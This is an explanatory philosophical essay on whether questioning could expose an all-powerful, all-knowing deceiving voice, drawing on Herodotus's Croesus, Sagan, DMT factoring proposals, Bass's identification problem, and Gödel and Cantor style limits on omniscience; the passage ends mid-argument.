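# Could Questioning Unmask an All-Powerful, All-Knowing Deceiver?

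## What is being asked, and about what kind of being?

Epistemology, the study of knowledge, has long been interested in beings that know and can do far more than people, such as gods, angels and demons. Suppose a voice correctly answers every question that a person, the questioner, can check, and says that it is good. What can the questioner learn by asking it more questions? The questioner has limited knowledge and must decide what to believe. The voice may belong to a good being or to a deceiver, meaning a being that wants the questioner to hold some false belief, here above all the belief that it is good.

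### Four things a questioner might want to establish

A questioner may want to know that the being knows more than humans do, that it knows everything, that a particular statement it has made is true, or that it is good. These are easy to confuse in conversation. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey of how people guard against misinformation, give the basic reason for separating them. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning that they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that they intend to share it with this particular audience. Their example is Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, even though she knows just as much about them then.

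Judging informants this finely takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Someone who hears a voice answer forty hard questions will also form an impression of it, probably one that goes beyond how much it knows.

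Even if a being's answers show that its knowledge is superhuman, they can't show that it is complete, because any series of answers is finite and leaves open what the being would have said to the questions nobody asked. The philosopher Robert Bass makes the same point about power. A being that has never had difficulty carrying out its will may never have tried anything beyond its powers, or may have had help that it did not notice. Bass uses the term "identification problem" for the difficulty of knowing that a particular being, even oneself, is the one with an unlimited attribute. A being could therefore say "I know everything" sincerely and still be wrong.

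Complete knowledge doesn't guarantee true statements either, since a being that knows the true answer may give another. But the questioner can sometimes establish a statement without trusting the speaker. If a man says he has a seashell in his pocket, his listener has only his word for it until he takes it out and she can see it. Sperber and colleagues use this example to illustrate the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between meaning something and showing it. Grice himself pointed to logical argument as an awkward case for his analysis, because the speaker states the conclusion, but the premises, rather than trust in the speaker, are supposed to convince the listener.

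Finally, someone with bad intentions can tell the truth. A confidence trickster repays small loans promptly so that he will be trusted with a large one. False statements don't prove bad intentions either. Leitz (2022), in *The Genealogy of Demonology*, a history of sceptical arguments about deceivers, remarks that even an angel or a good god might want to mislead people for their own good. So a questioner who asks whether the voice is good should decide beforehand whether a well-meant lie would count against it.

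Two sorts of question correspond to these aims. A test of ability is a question whose answer gives evidence of what the being knows or can do. For example, the questioner shuffles a pack of cards, lays one face down without looking at it, and asks what it is. A test of character is a question whose answer is meant to show whether the being is honest or good, such as "Would you lie to me if it suited you?" A capable deceiver has good reason to name the card correctly, since doing so makes the questioner more willing to listen to whatever else it says. Even small children have some grasp of the distinction between ability and character. Sperber and colleagues report that by the age of four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will provide false information, although unreliable informants typically present themselves as benevolent and competent.

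### All-knowing and all-powerful, but good?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the standard definition of complete knowledge, which is that a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Such a being also knows which propositions are false, because for every false proposition there is a true proposition that the first is false.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the future an omniscient being knows. Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion, holds that omniscience does not include foreknowledge of future free actions. Open theists hold that God does not know all of the future, in order to leave room for human freedom. If omniscience covers free choices, an omniscient being would know in advance what a questioner will make up on the spot, but on the narrower view it might not.

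Omnipotence is complete power, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, an omnipotent being can bring about any state of affairs, even an impossible one. Descartes seems to have thought of it this way. Aquinas and Maimonides considered the idea incoherent, because if some agent could bring about a shapeless cube, then a shapeless cube would be possible, and it is not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Western tradition since Aquinas has almost universally rejected the view that omnipotence extends to the logically absurd. In the second sense, omnipotence is maximal power, meaning that no being could have more power overall. For most purposes this can be treated as the power to do whatever is logically possible, though there are complications. On the usual view, not even an omnipotent being can now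 make it true that a raindrop fell yesterday if none did, but it could presumably still create a puddle and a memory of rain.

Neither definition covers what the being wants, and goodness depends largely on what a being wants and does about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* describes perfect goodness as an excellence of desires, character and actions, and assumes that a morally good being favours the well-being of humans and at least some other sentient creatures. John Stuart Mill argued in 1865 that "good" should keep its familiar meaning, because saying that God's goodness may differ in kind from man's amounts to saying that God may not be good. Similarly, if the voice calls itself good but means something else by the word, its claim can be true in its own sense and still mislead the questioner.

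On the face of it, a being could be all-knowing, all-powerful and wicked. In *The evil-god challenge*, Law (2010) asks religious believers why they should consider belief in an omnipotent, omniscient and all-good god significantly more reasonable than belief in an omnipotent, omniscient and all-evil one. Law (2024) describes the evil god as similar to the good one except in one crucial respect, its goodness. His challenge concerns what the good and evil in the world are evidence for, not what a voice says about itself, but it clearly describes the being that a questioner has to worry about.

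Some philosophers think the idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing deceiver is contradictory. Swinburne argues that a being with complete knowledge and complete freedom must be morally perfect, because its knowledge would make it aware of moral truths and moved by them, and its freedom would ensure that nothing stopped it from acting on them. *The Evil God Challenge* (2015), a reply to Law's paper of nearly the same title, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an omniscient being would know what every pain is like, and would not freely create pains that it would have to share. It also argues that an omnipotent being would choose to be rational, and that a purely rational being chooses what it believes to be good.

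Much depends on whether reason requires morality. If an agent always has most reason to do what is morally best, a perfectly rational being that nothing can stop will be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view of reasons controversial, and notes that some philosophers deny that an agent must have any reason at all to do what morality demands. The argument from pain also depends on the premise that knowing what a pain is like involves suffering it, or something close enough to suffering to deter the being.

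Another argument is that two omnipotent beings cannot coexist. Suppose one tried to move a feather while the other tried to keep it still. Intuitively, neither would affect the feather, and a being that cannot move a feather is not omnipotent. If a perfectly good omnipotent God exists necessarily and eternally, an omnipotent villain is therefore impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this argument and several attempts to avoid its conclusion.

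Even if one of these arguments is sound, it helps the questioner only if she can establish that the voice is the kind of being the argument describes. Each argument starts from a being with complete knowledge, power or freedom, or from the existence of God. None of them applies to a being that merely knows and can do far more than any human.

### How an answer can be evidence

Whether an answer counts in favour of the voice depends on how a deceiver would have replied to the same question. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the answer if the being is good by its probability if the being is a deceiver. A ratio above 1 favours goodness, a ratio below 1 favours deceit, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither.

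An ordinary witness can serve as an example, with "honest" and "lying" in place of "good" and "deceiver". A man says he spent Tuesday evening in a certain restaurant. The detective knows the lights failed there at nine o'clock, but she hasn't told anyone. She asks him whether anything unusual happened. Suppose a man who was there would mention the lights 90 times in 100, and a man who wasn't would guess it 3 times in 100. If he mentions them, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.03, which is 30. If the detective initially thought he was ten times more likely to be lying than honest, she should now think he is three times more likely to be honest than lying. If he doesn't mention them, the ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.97, so the odds that he is honest fall to about a tenth of what they were.

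If she had asked "Are you telling me the truth?", an honest man and a liar would both have said yes. The ratio would be 1, so the answer would not have changed how likely she thought he was to be lying.

If a waiter had told the liar about the lights, and the liar also mentioned them 90 times in 100, the ratio for the first question would be 1 instead of 30, even though its wording is the same. How much a question can reveal depends on what the person answering it knows and controls.

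### Four grades of power

For that reason, it helps to say how powerful the supposed deceiver is. The scale below is specific to this report and is not a standard classification in philosophy. Each grade includes the ones before it.

1. The being reasons without limit but cannot foresee the questioner's random choices. A chess master may see every line of play and still not know which colour the toss of a coin will give him.
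2. The being foresees those choices. It is in the position of a pupil who saw the examination paper the night before.
3. The being controls chance events and outward evidence, like a crooked casino that loads the dice and also keeps the record of past throws.
4. The being alters the questioner's memory and reasoning. Someone who slips a drug into a guest's wine can leave him unsure of what he agreed to and unable to add up the bill.

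The scale measures only power, so a good being can stand at any point on it. Its grades also do not correspond exactly to the traditional attributes. An omniscient being that knows the whole future has the foresight of grade 2, whether or not it can load a die. On the narrower view of omniscience, it may lack that foresight, at least where the questioner chooses freely. An omnipotent being would seem to have the powers of grades 3 and 4, since loaded dice and false memories are possible. But a deceiver need not be omnipotent to have those powers, and the drugged wine requires no supernatural power.

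### A deceiver that answers

Philosophers have written a great deal about another powerful deceiver, who never speaks. The best-known version is Descartes's evil demon. Leitz calls a story of this kind a demon scenario if some broad or important class of things that are presumably true in the actual world is false in the scenario, and no evidence can distinguish the scenario from the actual world. A modern case is the brain in a vat, to which scientists feed all the experiences of an ordinary life through electrodes. A person with a body would have been just as likely to observe whatever the brain observes, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible piece of evidence.

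Ordinary dreams do not meet this standard. Leitz quotes the philosopher Penelope Maddy on her own lucid dreams, in which she can often push a hand through an apparently solid object but cannot get stable information from a clock. A sleeper who thinks to try these things has a test with a ratio well away from 1.

A victim in a vat doesn't know there is anyone to question. The questioner, by contrast, is dealing with a voice that has announced itself and made claims, and she chooses what to ask it and in what order. She can compare answers it gives on different days, or ask for something she can check herself. The voice may decline to reply, but a refusal has a likelihood ratio like any other response. In a demon scenario, that ratio is 1 by definition. Anyone who claims that a perfect deceiver in conversation would also keep it at 1, whatever the questioner asked, has to argue for that claim.

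## Can a question prove superhuman or unlimited knowledge?

A test of ability is most useful when the questioner can check the answer without trusting whoever gave it. She might ask about a fact only she knows, set a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, or ask for a prediction and see whether it comes true. Any of these could give her strong evidence that the voice knows more than humans do. Showing that it knows everything is much harder, and may be impossible.

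### Croesus and the oracles

In *Histories* (A. D. Godley's translation, 1920), the Greek historian Herodotus tells how Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, tested seven oracles before deciding whether to attack the Persians. An oracle was a shrine where people believed a god or a dead hero answered questions. Croesus sent messengers to all seven and told them all to count the days from their departure, ask on the hundredth day what Croesus was doing, and bring back the answers in writing.

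After the messengers had gone, Croesus thought of something he believed nobody could guess. On the hundredth day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. At Delphi, the priestess of Apollo told the messengers that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze below and bronze above. Croesus was convinced, and he also accepted the oracle of the hero Amphiaraus, although Herodotus could not find out what it had answered.

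In *Testing the Oracles*, part of a commentary on Herodotus, Arieti says he believes this is the first such test in recorded European history. It was a good test. Croesus chose the meal after the messengers left, so they could not have revealed it. They asked their question on the day he cooked it, so nobody who saw the cauldron had time to carry the news to Greece. It is less certain that any of this happened. Arieti quotes two earlier commentators, How and Wells, who suspected that either Delphi invented the story or Croesus arranged the result for the benefit of his Greek allies.

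The priestess had also claimed to know the number of the grains of sand and the extent of the sea. Croesus had checked her answer about the tortoise but had no way to check her claim about the sand.

Croesus sent Delphi enormous gifts, including 117 ingots of refined gold or gold-silver alloy, and then asked whether he should go to war. Delphi and Amphiaraus both answered that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked the Persians, and advised him to ally with the most powerful of the Greeks. He attacked and destroyed his own empire when the Persians took his capital. When he complained, the priestess replied that he should have asked whose empire the god meant. He had also misunderstood an earlier answer about a mule, which referred to the Persian king Cyrus because his mother was a Mede and his father a Persian of lower rank.

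Croesus had tested only whether Delphi knew things, but he then relied on it to be candid and helpful too. An oracle that wished him harm would have given the same correct answer about the tortoise just as readily, so that answer was almost no evidence about its intentions.

Herodotus has Croesus accept that the fault was his own, but the priestess's defence is weaker than it sounds. In *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus*, Arieti points out that the prophecy looks ambiguous on its own, but together with the advice about allies it clearly suggests a Persian defeat. Yet Herodotus doesn't portray Apollo as malicious. The priestess says the god delayed the city's fall by three years and saved Croesus from burning. Even a being that is well disposed towards a questioner can apparently give him a true answer that ruins him.

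### Facts that the questioner doesn't know either

Croesus knew what was in the cauldron, but this didn't undermine his test, because the answer came back in writing from another country and could hardly have come from his own mind. But if someone hears a voice that nobody else can hear, her own imagination might be producing it, and her imagination can draw on anything she knows. So she needs to ask about something she doesn't yet know but can check afterwards, like the face-down card in the earlier example.

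A guesser has one chance in 52 of naming the card. If the full pack is reshuffled before each guess, the chance of guessing five cards in a row is about one in 380 million.

Donald Hoffman and Andrew Gallimore have proposed a test of this kind for the beings that people report meeting under the drug N,N-dimethyltryptamine, or DMT. According to The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades* (2026), a computer in a sealed room would display either blue or yellow at random while a subject tries to learn the colour from one of the beings. A guess would be right half the time, but twenty correct answers in a row would happen by chance only about once in a million attempts. In another proposed experiment, two isolated subjects would try to pass a random word to each other through a being they both meet. Hoffman and Gallimore's paper had not yet been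 peer reviewed, and they treat hallucination as the default explanation.

Passing a hidden-fact test shows that the being has access to information, which needn't take much intelligence. A man with a camera under the table, for example, can name every card. To test whether the being can work out things that people can't, the questioner has to set it a problem.

### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

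The astronomer Carl Sagan sometimes received letters from people who said they were in contact with extraterrestrials and invited him to ask these beings anything. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, he describes the questions he prepared. He asked for a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. He also asked for a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He wrote out both problems because extraterrestrials would not know their human names. He never got an answer to these requests, but he almost always got one to questions like "Should we be good?"

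The pattern is what one would expect if the letter-writers wrote the replies themselves, since anyone can answer a vague moral question. Sagan suggests looking for questions that no human knows the answer to, but whose correct answers people would immediately recognise. He says these are harder to devise outside mathematics. One could ask where a particular lost ship lies, since searching the ocean floor might take decades but a diver can check a given position in a day.

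Sagan's requests have drawbacks. Only a trained mathematician could check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and no being could prove the Goldbach conjecture if it is false. A better problem would have an answer that certainly exists and that almost anyone could check.

Rodriguez (2006), in *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*, proposed that DMT users ask the beings they encounter to factor a large number. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to make it, and a prime is a whole number above 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself. Users would memorise the number before taking the drug and bring back one of its factors. Rodriguez chose numbers with exactly two prime factors so that a subject who remembers one can find the other by division.

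One of his examples is 11,111, which is small enough to factor by hand. The obvious method is to try each prime in turn. The first twelve, from 2 to 37, all leave remainders. The thirteenth, 41, goes in exactly 271 times, and 271 is itself prime. Someone who is told the answer "41 and 271" can skip these divisions and just multiply. Forty times 271 is 10,840, and one more 271 makes 11,111.

As a number grows, finding its factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a coded message that people could read only by factoring a 129-digit number. More than 600 volunteers, using about 1,600 machines, spent six months factoring it in 1993 and 1994. Checking their answer means multiplying a 64-digit number by a 65-digit one. By long multiplication, that takes 4,160 single-digit multiplications and many additions, which a patient person could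 do with a pencil in a few days. Interactive proofs, in which a limited checker puts random questions to an untrusted prover, make it possible to verify some claims that are too long to check directly.

### What a pass shows

How impressive a correct answer is depends on what else could have produced it. If the questioner might be imagining the voice, a factoring test works only if she doesn't already know the factors. Suppose she multiplies two primes she has picked and asks the voice to factor the result. A correct answer would show only that some part of her mind remembers the primes.

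She must also be unable to work the factors out. Rodriguez says the problem should be too hard for any normal subject, but some of his examples aren't. One is 23,467, which is 31 times 757. Since 31 is the eleventh prime, a schoolchild could find it in a few minutes by the method above. He also acknowledges that a correct answer might mean the drug had improved the subject's mathematical ability. *Break Out of the Simulation Day* (2019), an essay on the blog Qualia Computing, raises the same concern but limits it to moderately hard problems. It argues that if a being factored a 3,000-digit number in ten seconds, the subject could reasonably conclude that the being existed outside her mind.

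Other people will also suspect fraud. The writer Gwern, in *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, rejects using one of the numbers that the company RSA Laboratories published as public challenges, because independent beings are so improbable to begin with that a correct answer would only persuade people that someone had stolen the factors or hacked a computer. Gwern suggests a number of at least 800 digits, which even a very big company couldn't factor. If 800 digits are too many to handle, a 400-digit number might do, provided that everyone can see how the experimenter generated it. Taking the digits from a fixed place in pi, for instance, would make it hard to secretly choose the factors first.

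Rodriguez's version with two subjects offers some protection against self-deception. One subject gives the beings a number that nobody else knows, and a second subject, who has never seen the number, tries to return with a factor. The second subject therefore can't have done the arithmetic unconsciously. The two could still collude, so a sceptic would want to keep them apart.

If the voice passes a version of the test that rules all this out, the questioner has good reason to think the answer came from something with an ability that people lack. That ability might be enormous computing power or a shortcut that people have missed, since nobody has proved that factoring large numbers must be slow. The voice may also have got the answer from someone else. What exceeds human ability also changes with time. The factors of the same 129-digit number would have astonished people in 1978 but were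 in print by 1995. Computers now solve some open mathematical problems without being anywhere near omniscient, so passing the test doesn't show that the voice knows everything.

### What a failure shows

*Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person* (Alexander, 2015) is a short story based on Rodriguez's proposal. The narrator takes DMT and asks a cactus person and a big green bat to factor a 100-digit number. They reply with talk of love and joy. He argues that a correct answer would persuade the world to listen to them, but they still refuse. The bat eventually tells him that he is like a driver searching the dashboard for the button that will get him out of the car. After he wakes up, the cactus person checks its answer, a pair of numbers, with the bat, which says it got the same result.

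Their answer is correct, but the narrator chose his number poorly. He used RSA-100, the smallest of the public challenge numbers, which mathematicians factored in 1991, within two weeks of its publication. If the bat had told him the factors, a sceptic could have said he had already seen them somewhere.

The story is fiction, so it provides no evidence about real visions, but it illustrates why a failed test doesn't prove ignorance. A being may know the answer and have reasons to withhold it. A failure is still some evidence that the being isn't real. Suppose a real being would give the right answer one time in five, and a hallucination never would. The likelihood ratio for a failure, comparing a real being with a hallucination, is 0.8 divided by 1, so one failure reduces the odds that the being is real by a fifth. Ten failures would reduce them to about a ninth of their original value, as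 long as the attempts were independent. If the being has decided never to answer, like the bat, later failures add no evidence beyond the first.

Experimenters would also need many attempts. Gwern calculates that after ten requests without a reply, someone who started with no view about how often the beings reply could still reasonably believe they reply up to 28 per cent of the time. A subject who does get an answer may forget it before reporting it, particularly if it is 200 digits long.

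Sagan's correspondents are easier to judge. They claimed that the extraterrestrials would answer anything, but the extraterrestrials answered only when a correct reply didn't require knowledge that people lacked. A general dislike of tests might also explain this, but ignorance is a more natural explanation.

### Predictions checked later

A prediction is useful as a test because nobody can look up the answer when the being gives it. But the questioner has to wait for the result, and she may need to act before she has it. Croesus learned what the prophecy meant only when it was too late to change his mind.

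The prophecy Croesus received was a poor test in any case. If two great empires fight until one falls, a great empire will fall whoever wins, so a priestess with no foresight could have said the same thing. Croesus could have seen this beforehand by asking what result would prove her wrong, because a drawn war would but a Lydian defeat would not.

Sagan applies the idea to the warnings that people say they have received from visitors in flying saucers. In earlier reports the visitors warned about nuclear war, and in later ones about the environment and AIDS. He asks why none of them warned people in the 1950s about the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, or in the 1970s about HIV. The visitors apparently knew about as much as the people who reported meeting them. An early warning of either danger, written down at the time, would have been useful and also strong evidence of superhuman knowledge.

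Even a precise prediction that comes true may not show foresight. *Break Out of the Simulation Day* lists tomorrow's lottery numbers among the things one might ask a being to predict. A being that can't see the future could still get the numbers right by moving the balls. Such a being has the power over chance events that marks grade 3 on this report's scale. The questioner would know that she was dealing with something extraordinary, but not whether it had predicted the result or caused it.

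### Could any number of correct answers show that a being knows everything?

Suppose the questioner has a list of a million questions whose answers she can check. She picks 300 at random, and the voice gets all of them right. If it would get 1 per cent or more of the whole list wrong, it had at most about a 5 per cent chance of doing this. She can therefore be fairly confident that it knows nearly everything on the list.

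But she chose the questions on her list because she could check the answers. A being with vast knowledge is most likely to be ignorant of things far beyond human reach, and the list has no questions about those. Adding more questions doesn't help, because she can only add ones whose answers she can check.

Robert Bass goes further and argues that even the being itself could not know that it was omniscient. Bass imagines Todd, who supposedly knows every fact about the present state of the world. He also imagines "hiders", beings that can perfectly conceal their existence from everyone else. His argument runs as follows.

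1. If a hider is in hiding, there is a fact that Todd doesn't know, namely that the hider exists.
2. If there are no hiders but there could have been, Todd may correctly believe that there are none. But everything would have seemed the same to him if one had been hiding. He is right by luck, and a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.
3. If hiders are impossible and Todd doesn't know it, he is again missing a fact.
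4. So if Todd is omniscient, he must know that hiders are impossible.

It is hard to see how Todd could know that there are no hiders, beings that can hide from everyone. The idea of a hider contains no obvious contradiction, unlike the idea of a round square. Some other fact might still rule hiders out. If there is a "finder", from which nothing can hide, then there are no hiders. But before Todd can be sure that something is a finder, he has to be sure that nothing has escaped it, which is what he was trying to establish.

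Bass considers whether God would be in a better position than Todd. God might reason that no hider exists because he created everything and never created one. But on the orthodox view God himself is uncreated, so uncreated beings are possible, and a hider might be one.

God might instead have a proof that an omniscient being exists. One candidate is the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the idea of a being so great that no greater one is conceivable. Such a proof would rule out hiders, but it would not show which being was omniscient. Bass raises the same identification problem about power. A being that had such a proof and remembered an infinite past might still have always depended on a greater being it had never detected, and that greater being might be the omniscient one. It couldn't settle the matter by pointing to another of its divine attributes, because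 it would have the same difficulty knowing that it had that attribute. Bass concludes that no being can know that it is omniscient. Since an omniscient being would know this about itself, he infers that there isn't one.

A critic can reply that hiders may be impossible even if nobody can find a contradiction in them. Formal logic alone doesn't rule out a surface that is both red all over and green all over, but no such surface could exist. Bass accepts this point. He holds that an omniscient being and hiders can't both be possible in this fuller sense, and admits that he can't show which is possible. He maintains that the identification problem would remain even if hiders were impossible, because a being that knew this would still need a reason to think it was the omniscient one.

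That reply seems too quick. Bass says his argument requires only an ordinary conception of knowledge, and he allows that a woman called Susan can know that it is raining even if she can't rule out that a film crew is faking it with a special-effects machine. By that standard, an omniscient being might know that it was omniscient without having a non-circular argument for it, as long as its belief wasn't true by luck. Bass rejects a similar suggestion about Todd's knowledge that there are no hiders, because it assumes that hiders are possible. That reason no longer applies once he grants that they may be impossible, so he hasn't shown that there is no omniscient being. He also sets aside Swinburne's narrower conception of omniscience, which allows for truths that nobody can know.

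The questioner doesn't need Bass's conclusion, because she is in a much worse position than Todd. One being might know everything, and another might know everything except that a single hider exists. If she asks whether there are any hiders, both will sincerely say no. Both will also name her cards and factor her numbers. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 for every question whose answer she can check. She could rule out the second being if she knew that hiders were impossible, but she doesn't.

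She would face the same difficulty even if no being could hide perfectly. In a footnote, Bass imagines beings that can hide from humans but not from Martians, others that can hide from Martians but not from Jupiterians, and so on without end. There might then be no greatest possible knowledge, just as there is no largest whole number. A human who questioned the Martians and the Jupiterians couldn't tell which knew more about the beings hidden from her.

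### A more reasonable standard than certainty

In 2011 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked what would prove that a being in a mystical experience was God, and proposed asking it, "What question should I ask you?" The philosopher Eddy Nahmias liked the idea but didn't think it would identify God, because Nahmias himself could give a good answer. Nahmias (2011) added that nothing could provide proof by Descartes's standard, because the whole experience might be a dream or a simulation.

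He recommended inference to the best explanation instead, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the observations. The reader could ask the being for the ability to fly unassisted for an hour the next day, and for a cure for malaria and flu. If the reader then flew, and read in the newspapers that the diseases were disappearing, the best explanation would be that a very powerful being had done what the reader asked.

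This standard is sensible, and people often rely on it. A doctor can reasonably diagnose measles from a rash and a fever without ruling out a hoax. The standard also deals well with the suspicion that the voice is imaginary, because an imaginary voice couldn't cure strangers of malaria. A sceptic could reply that the newspapers are part of the dream, but that objection applies equally to any newspaper.

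Headlines about two diseases cured overnight wouldn't show that the being is omniscient or all-powerful. A being with limits to its other powers and knowledge would explain them just as well. Nahmias himself claims only that the being would be "pretty supreme". Somebody might argue that unlimited knowledge is still the better explanation because it is simpler, since a limit would have to fall at some particular point and one could ask why it fell there. But that argument would be no stronger after a thousand miracles than after one, so the reader would gain nothing by asking the being for more.

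## When is "your question is unanswerable" the correct reply?

A being may fail to answer a question because it doesn't know the answer or because, like the bat in Alexander's story, it would rather not say. It may also fail because the question has no correct answer of the kind requested. For example, the voice can't name the largest whole number, no matter how much it knows, because there isn't one.

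Here, a question is unanswerable if no reply of the form it demands is both possible and true, however much the answerer knows. The being can often still say something else that is true and useful, such as why the question has no answer.

### Questions that no being could answer

Some questions assume something false. No year is a correct answer to "In what year did Napoleon conquer Britain?", because he never did. Likewise, an honest being can't give a date in reply to "When did you stop lying to me?", because it never lied. The right response is to point out the false assumption. Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011) call this response a corrective in *The Paradox of the Question*.

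A yes-or-no question can also be unanswerable because each reply makes itself false. Suppose the questioner asks, "Will you answer no to this question?" If the voice says yes, it claims that it will answer no, but it has answered yes. If it says no, it claims that it won't answer no, but it just has. An honest being has to do something else, such as explain the problem or keep quiet.

If the voice keeps quiet, it hasn't answered no, so the correct answer to the question is no. The voice knows this, and a bystander could truthfully say, "No, it won't." But the voice can't truthfully give that answer, because giving it would make it false. A being that always lied could give either reply, since both would be lies. This kind of silence can even convey information, as in a well-known logic puzzle about three gods.

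The difficulty disappears if the question is instead "Will you answer yes to this question?", because the voice can truthfully answer either yes or no.

Some questions look like traps of this sort but can be answered. A famous example is whether God could create a stone so large that he could not lift it. Either answer seems to imply that there is something he can't do. *Omnipotence & omniscience*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, gives an answer for each of two senses of omnipotence. If omnipotence covers only what is possible, the answer is no, but this is no weakness, because a stone that an omnipotent being can't lift is impossible. If it also covers impossible things, the answer is yes, and God could lift the stone anyway.

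A demand for a prediction can be unanswerable when the person who hears the prediction is determined to prove it wrong. Suppose the questioner tells the voice to announce which hand she will raise. She will then raise the hand it doesn't name, so neither "left" nor "right" can be a true answer.

The voice may still know which hand she will raise. It could write down its prediction, seal it in an envelope and say nothing while she chose. If its predictions were right twenty times in a row, she would have excellent evidence that it could foresee her choices. Yet telling her any of those predictions beforehand would have made that prediction false.

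People can hear predictions about themselves without falsifying them, so the problem comes from how she has decided to react. Suppose she owns a red, a blue and a green hat. If the voice predicts red, she will wear blue, and if it predicts blue or green, she will wear green. The voice can then truthfully predict green. An announced prediction can come true only if the person would still do what it predicts after hearing it. If she is determined to defy every prediction, no prediction meets that condition.

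She also has to go through with it. If the voice foresees that she will lose her nerve, or is strong enough to hold her arm down, it can correctly answer "left".

### Questions about free choices

Some questions may be unanswerable because there is no fact that would answer them. Some philosophers think this is true of questions about what people will freely choose. One reason is an argument Nelson Pike published in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of it, outlined below.

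1. Suppose that eighty years ago God believed that Jones would mow his lawn tomorrow.
2. The past is fixed, so nobody can now do anything about what God believed then.
3. God can't be mistaken, so his having that belief guarantees that Jones will mow the lawn.
4. Nobody, including Jones, can therefore prevent the mowing, so Jones won't be doing it freely.

Each step has its critics. Followers of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham reply that God's belief about tomorrow isn't wholly a fact about the past, so it needn't be fixed as past events are. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, denied that whatever follows from something fixed must itself be fixed. Others say that Jones can stay indoors tomorrow, and that if he did, God would have believed something different eighty years ago. According to the encyclopedia, none of these replies is entirely convincing.

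Another response is to accept the argument and limit what an omniscient being knows. Peter Geach held that there is no future to be known apart from "present trends and tendencies". T. J. Mawson suggests that believers who think God exists in time should say God knows only how probable each possible future is. If Geach is right, "Will Jones mow his lawn tomorrow?" may have no true answer yet, and an omniscient being should say so.

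It would be different if there were already a fact about what Jones will do but no being could know it. The question would then have a true answer, and someone could guess it. A being that didn't know the answer would lack a piece of knowledge, even though no other being could know it either.

### Questions that do have answers

A question may have an answer that the hearer could never take in. In *The Best Question*, Varzi (2001) considers asking a truthful angel for every true proposition that can be put into at most a fixed number of words from a fixed vocabulary. The list would be finite but could be extremely long. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ ways to fill just twenty places. Even if only one string in a billion billion made a true statement, the angel would have 10⁶² statements to read out, which at one a second would take far longer than the present age of the universe.

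Varzi therefore asks for the most beneficial propositions first. Otherwise humanity might accidentally destroy the planet while the angel was still listing trivial truths. He also suggests that people write down what the angel says and tell their descendants to keep listening.

A question that has an answer could therefore get the reply "I know, but you would be dead before I finished" or "You couldn't understand it." Neither reply means that the question is unanswerable in the sense defined above.

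The term "undecidable", from logic, doesn't either. A statement is undecidable in a formal system (a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them) if the system can prove neither the statement nor its denial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a proof that a system strong enough for basic arithmetic always leaves some statements about whole numbers undecidable if it meets certain conditions, such as being free of contradictions and having axioms that a mechanical procedure can list.

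Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, applies this to omniscience by imagining an ideal knower who knows all the axioms of such a system and everything that follows from them. Grim says this knower "already knows too much to know everything", because Gödel's method produces a truth about numbers that the knower doesn't know. Adding that truth to the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a missing truth of its own.

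This doesn't rule out omniscience. Grim concludes only that an omniscient being can't be that kind of knower, and he says theologians might welcome the result, since many already hold that a divine mind is beyond human comprehension. The missing statement is true, and a being that isn't limited to deriving theorems from a list of axioms might know it.

In some cases, learning that a question is undecidable reveals its answer. Suppose the questioner asks about the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the voice replies that the usual axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove it. If the voice is right, the conjecture is true. If it were false, there would be a counterexample, and checking every pair of primes smaller than that number would give a disproof from the axioms.

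Other undecidable statements are harder to assess. The usual axioms of set theory don't settle the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Some philosophers and mathematicians believe it is still either true or false, while others think there is no fact of the matter. The questioner couldn't tell from a being's reply alone which side was right.

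### Is there such a thing as "all truths"?

According to Grim, the question "Do you know every truth?" may assume something false. His argument relies on Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. A subset is any selection of the members, including all of them or none.

For example, three people can form eight committees, counting the one with all three people and the one with nobody. Cantor proved that there are always more possible committees than people, even if there are infinitely many people. The proof needs no advanced mathematics.

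Suppose every committee could be assigned a different person as its secretary, with nobody left over. A secretary may or may not belong to the committee he serves. Now consider the committee of all the people who don't belong to the committee they serve. The Notre Dame slides, in their version of the proof, call its secretary Mr. X. If Mr. X belongs to this committee, he belongs to the committee he serves, so he shouldn't be on it. If he doesn't belong to it, he qualifies for membership, so he should be on it. Either way there is a contradiction, so no such assignment is possible. There are at least as many committees as people, because each person can form a committee of one, so there must be more committees than people.

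Grim applies the theorem to truths.

1. Suppose that there is a set of all truths.
2. Pick any truth, such as that 2 + 2 = 4. For each subset of the set of all truths, it is either true that the subset contains this truth or true that it doesn't.
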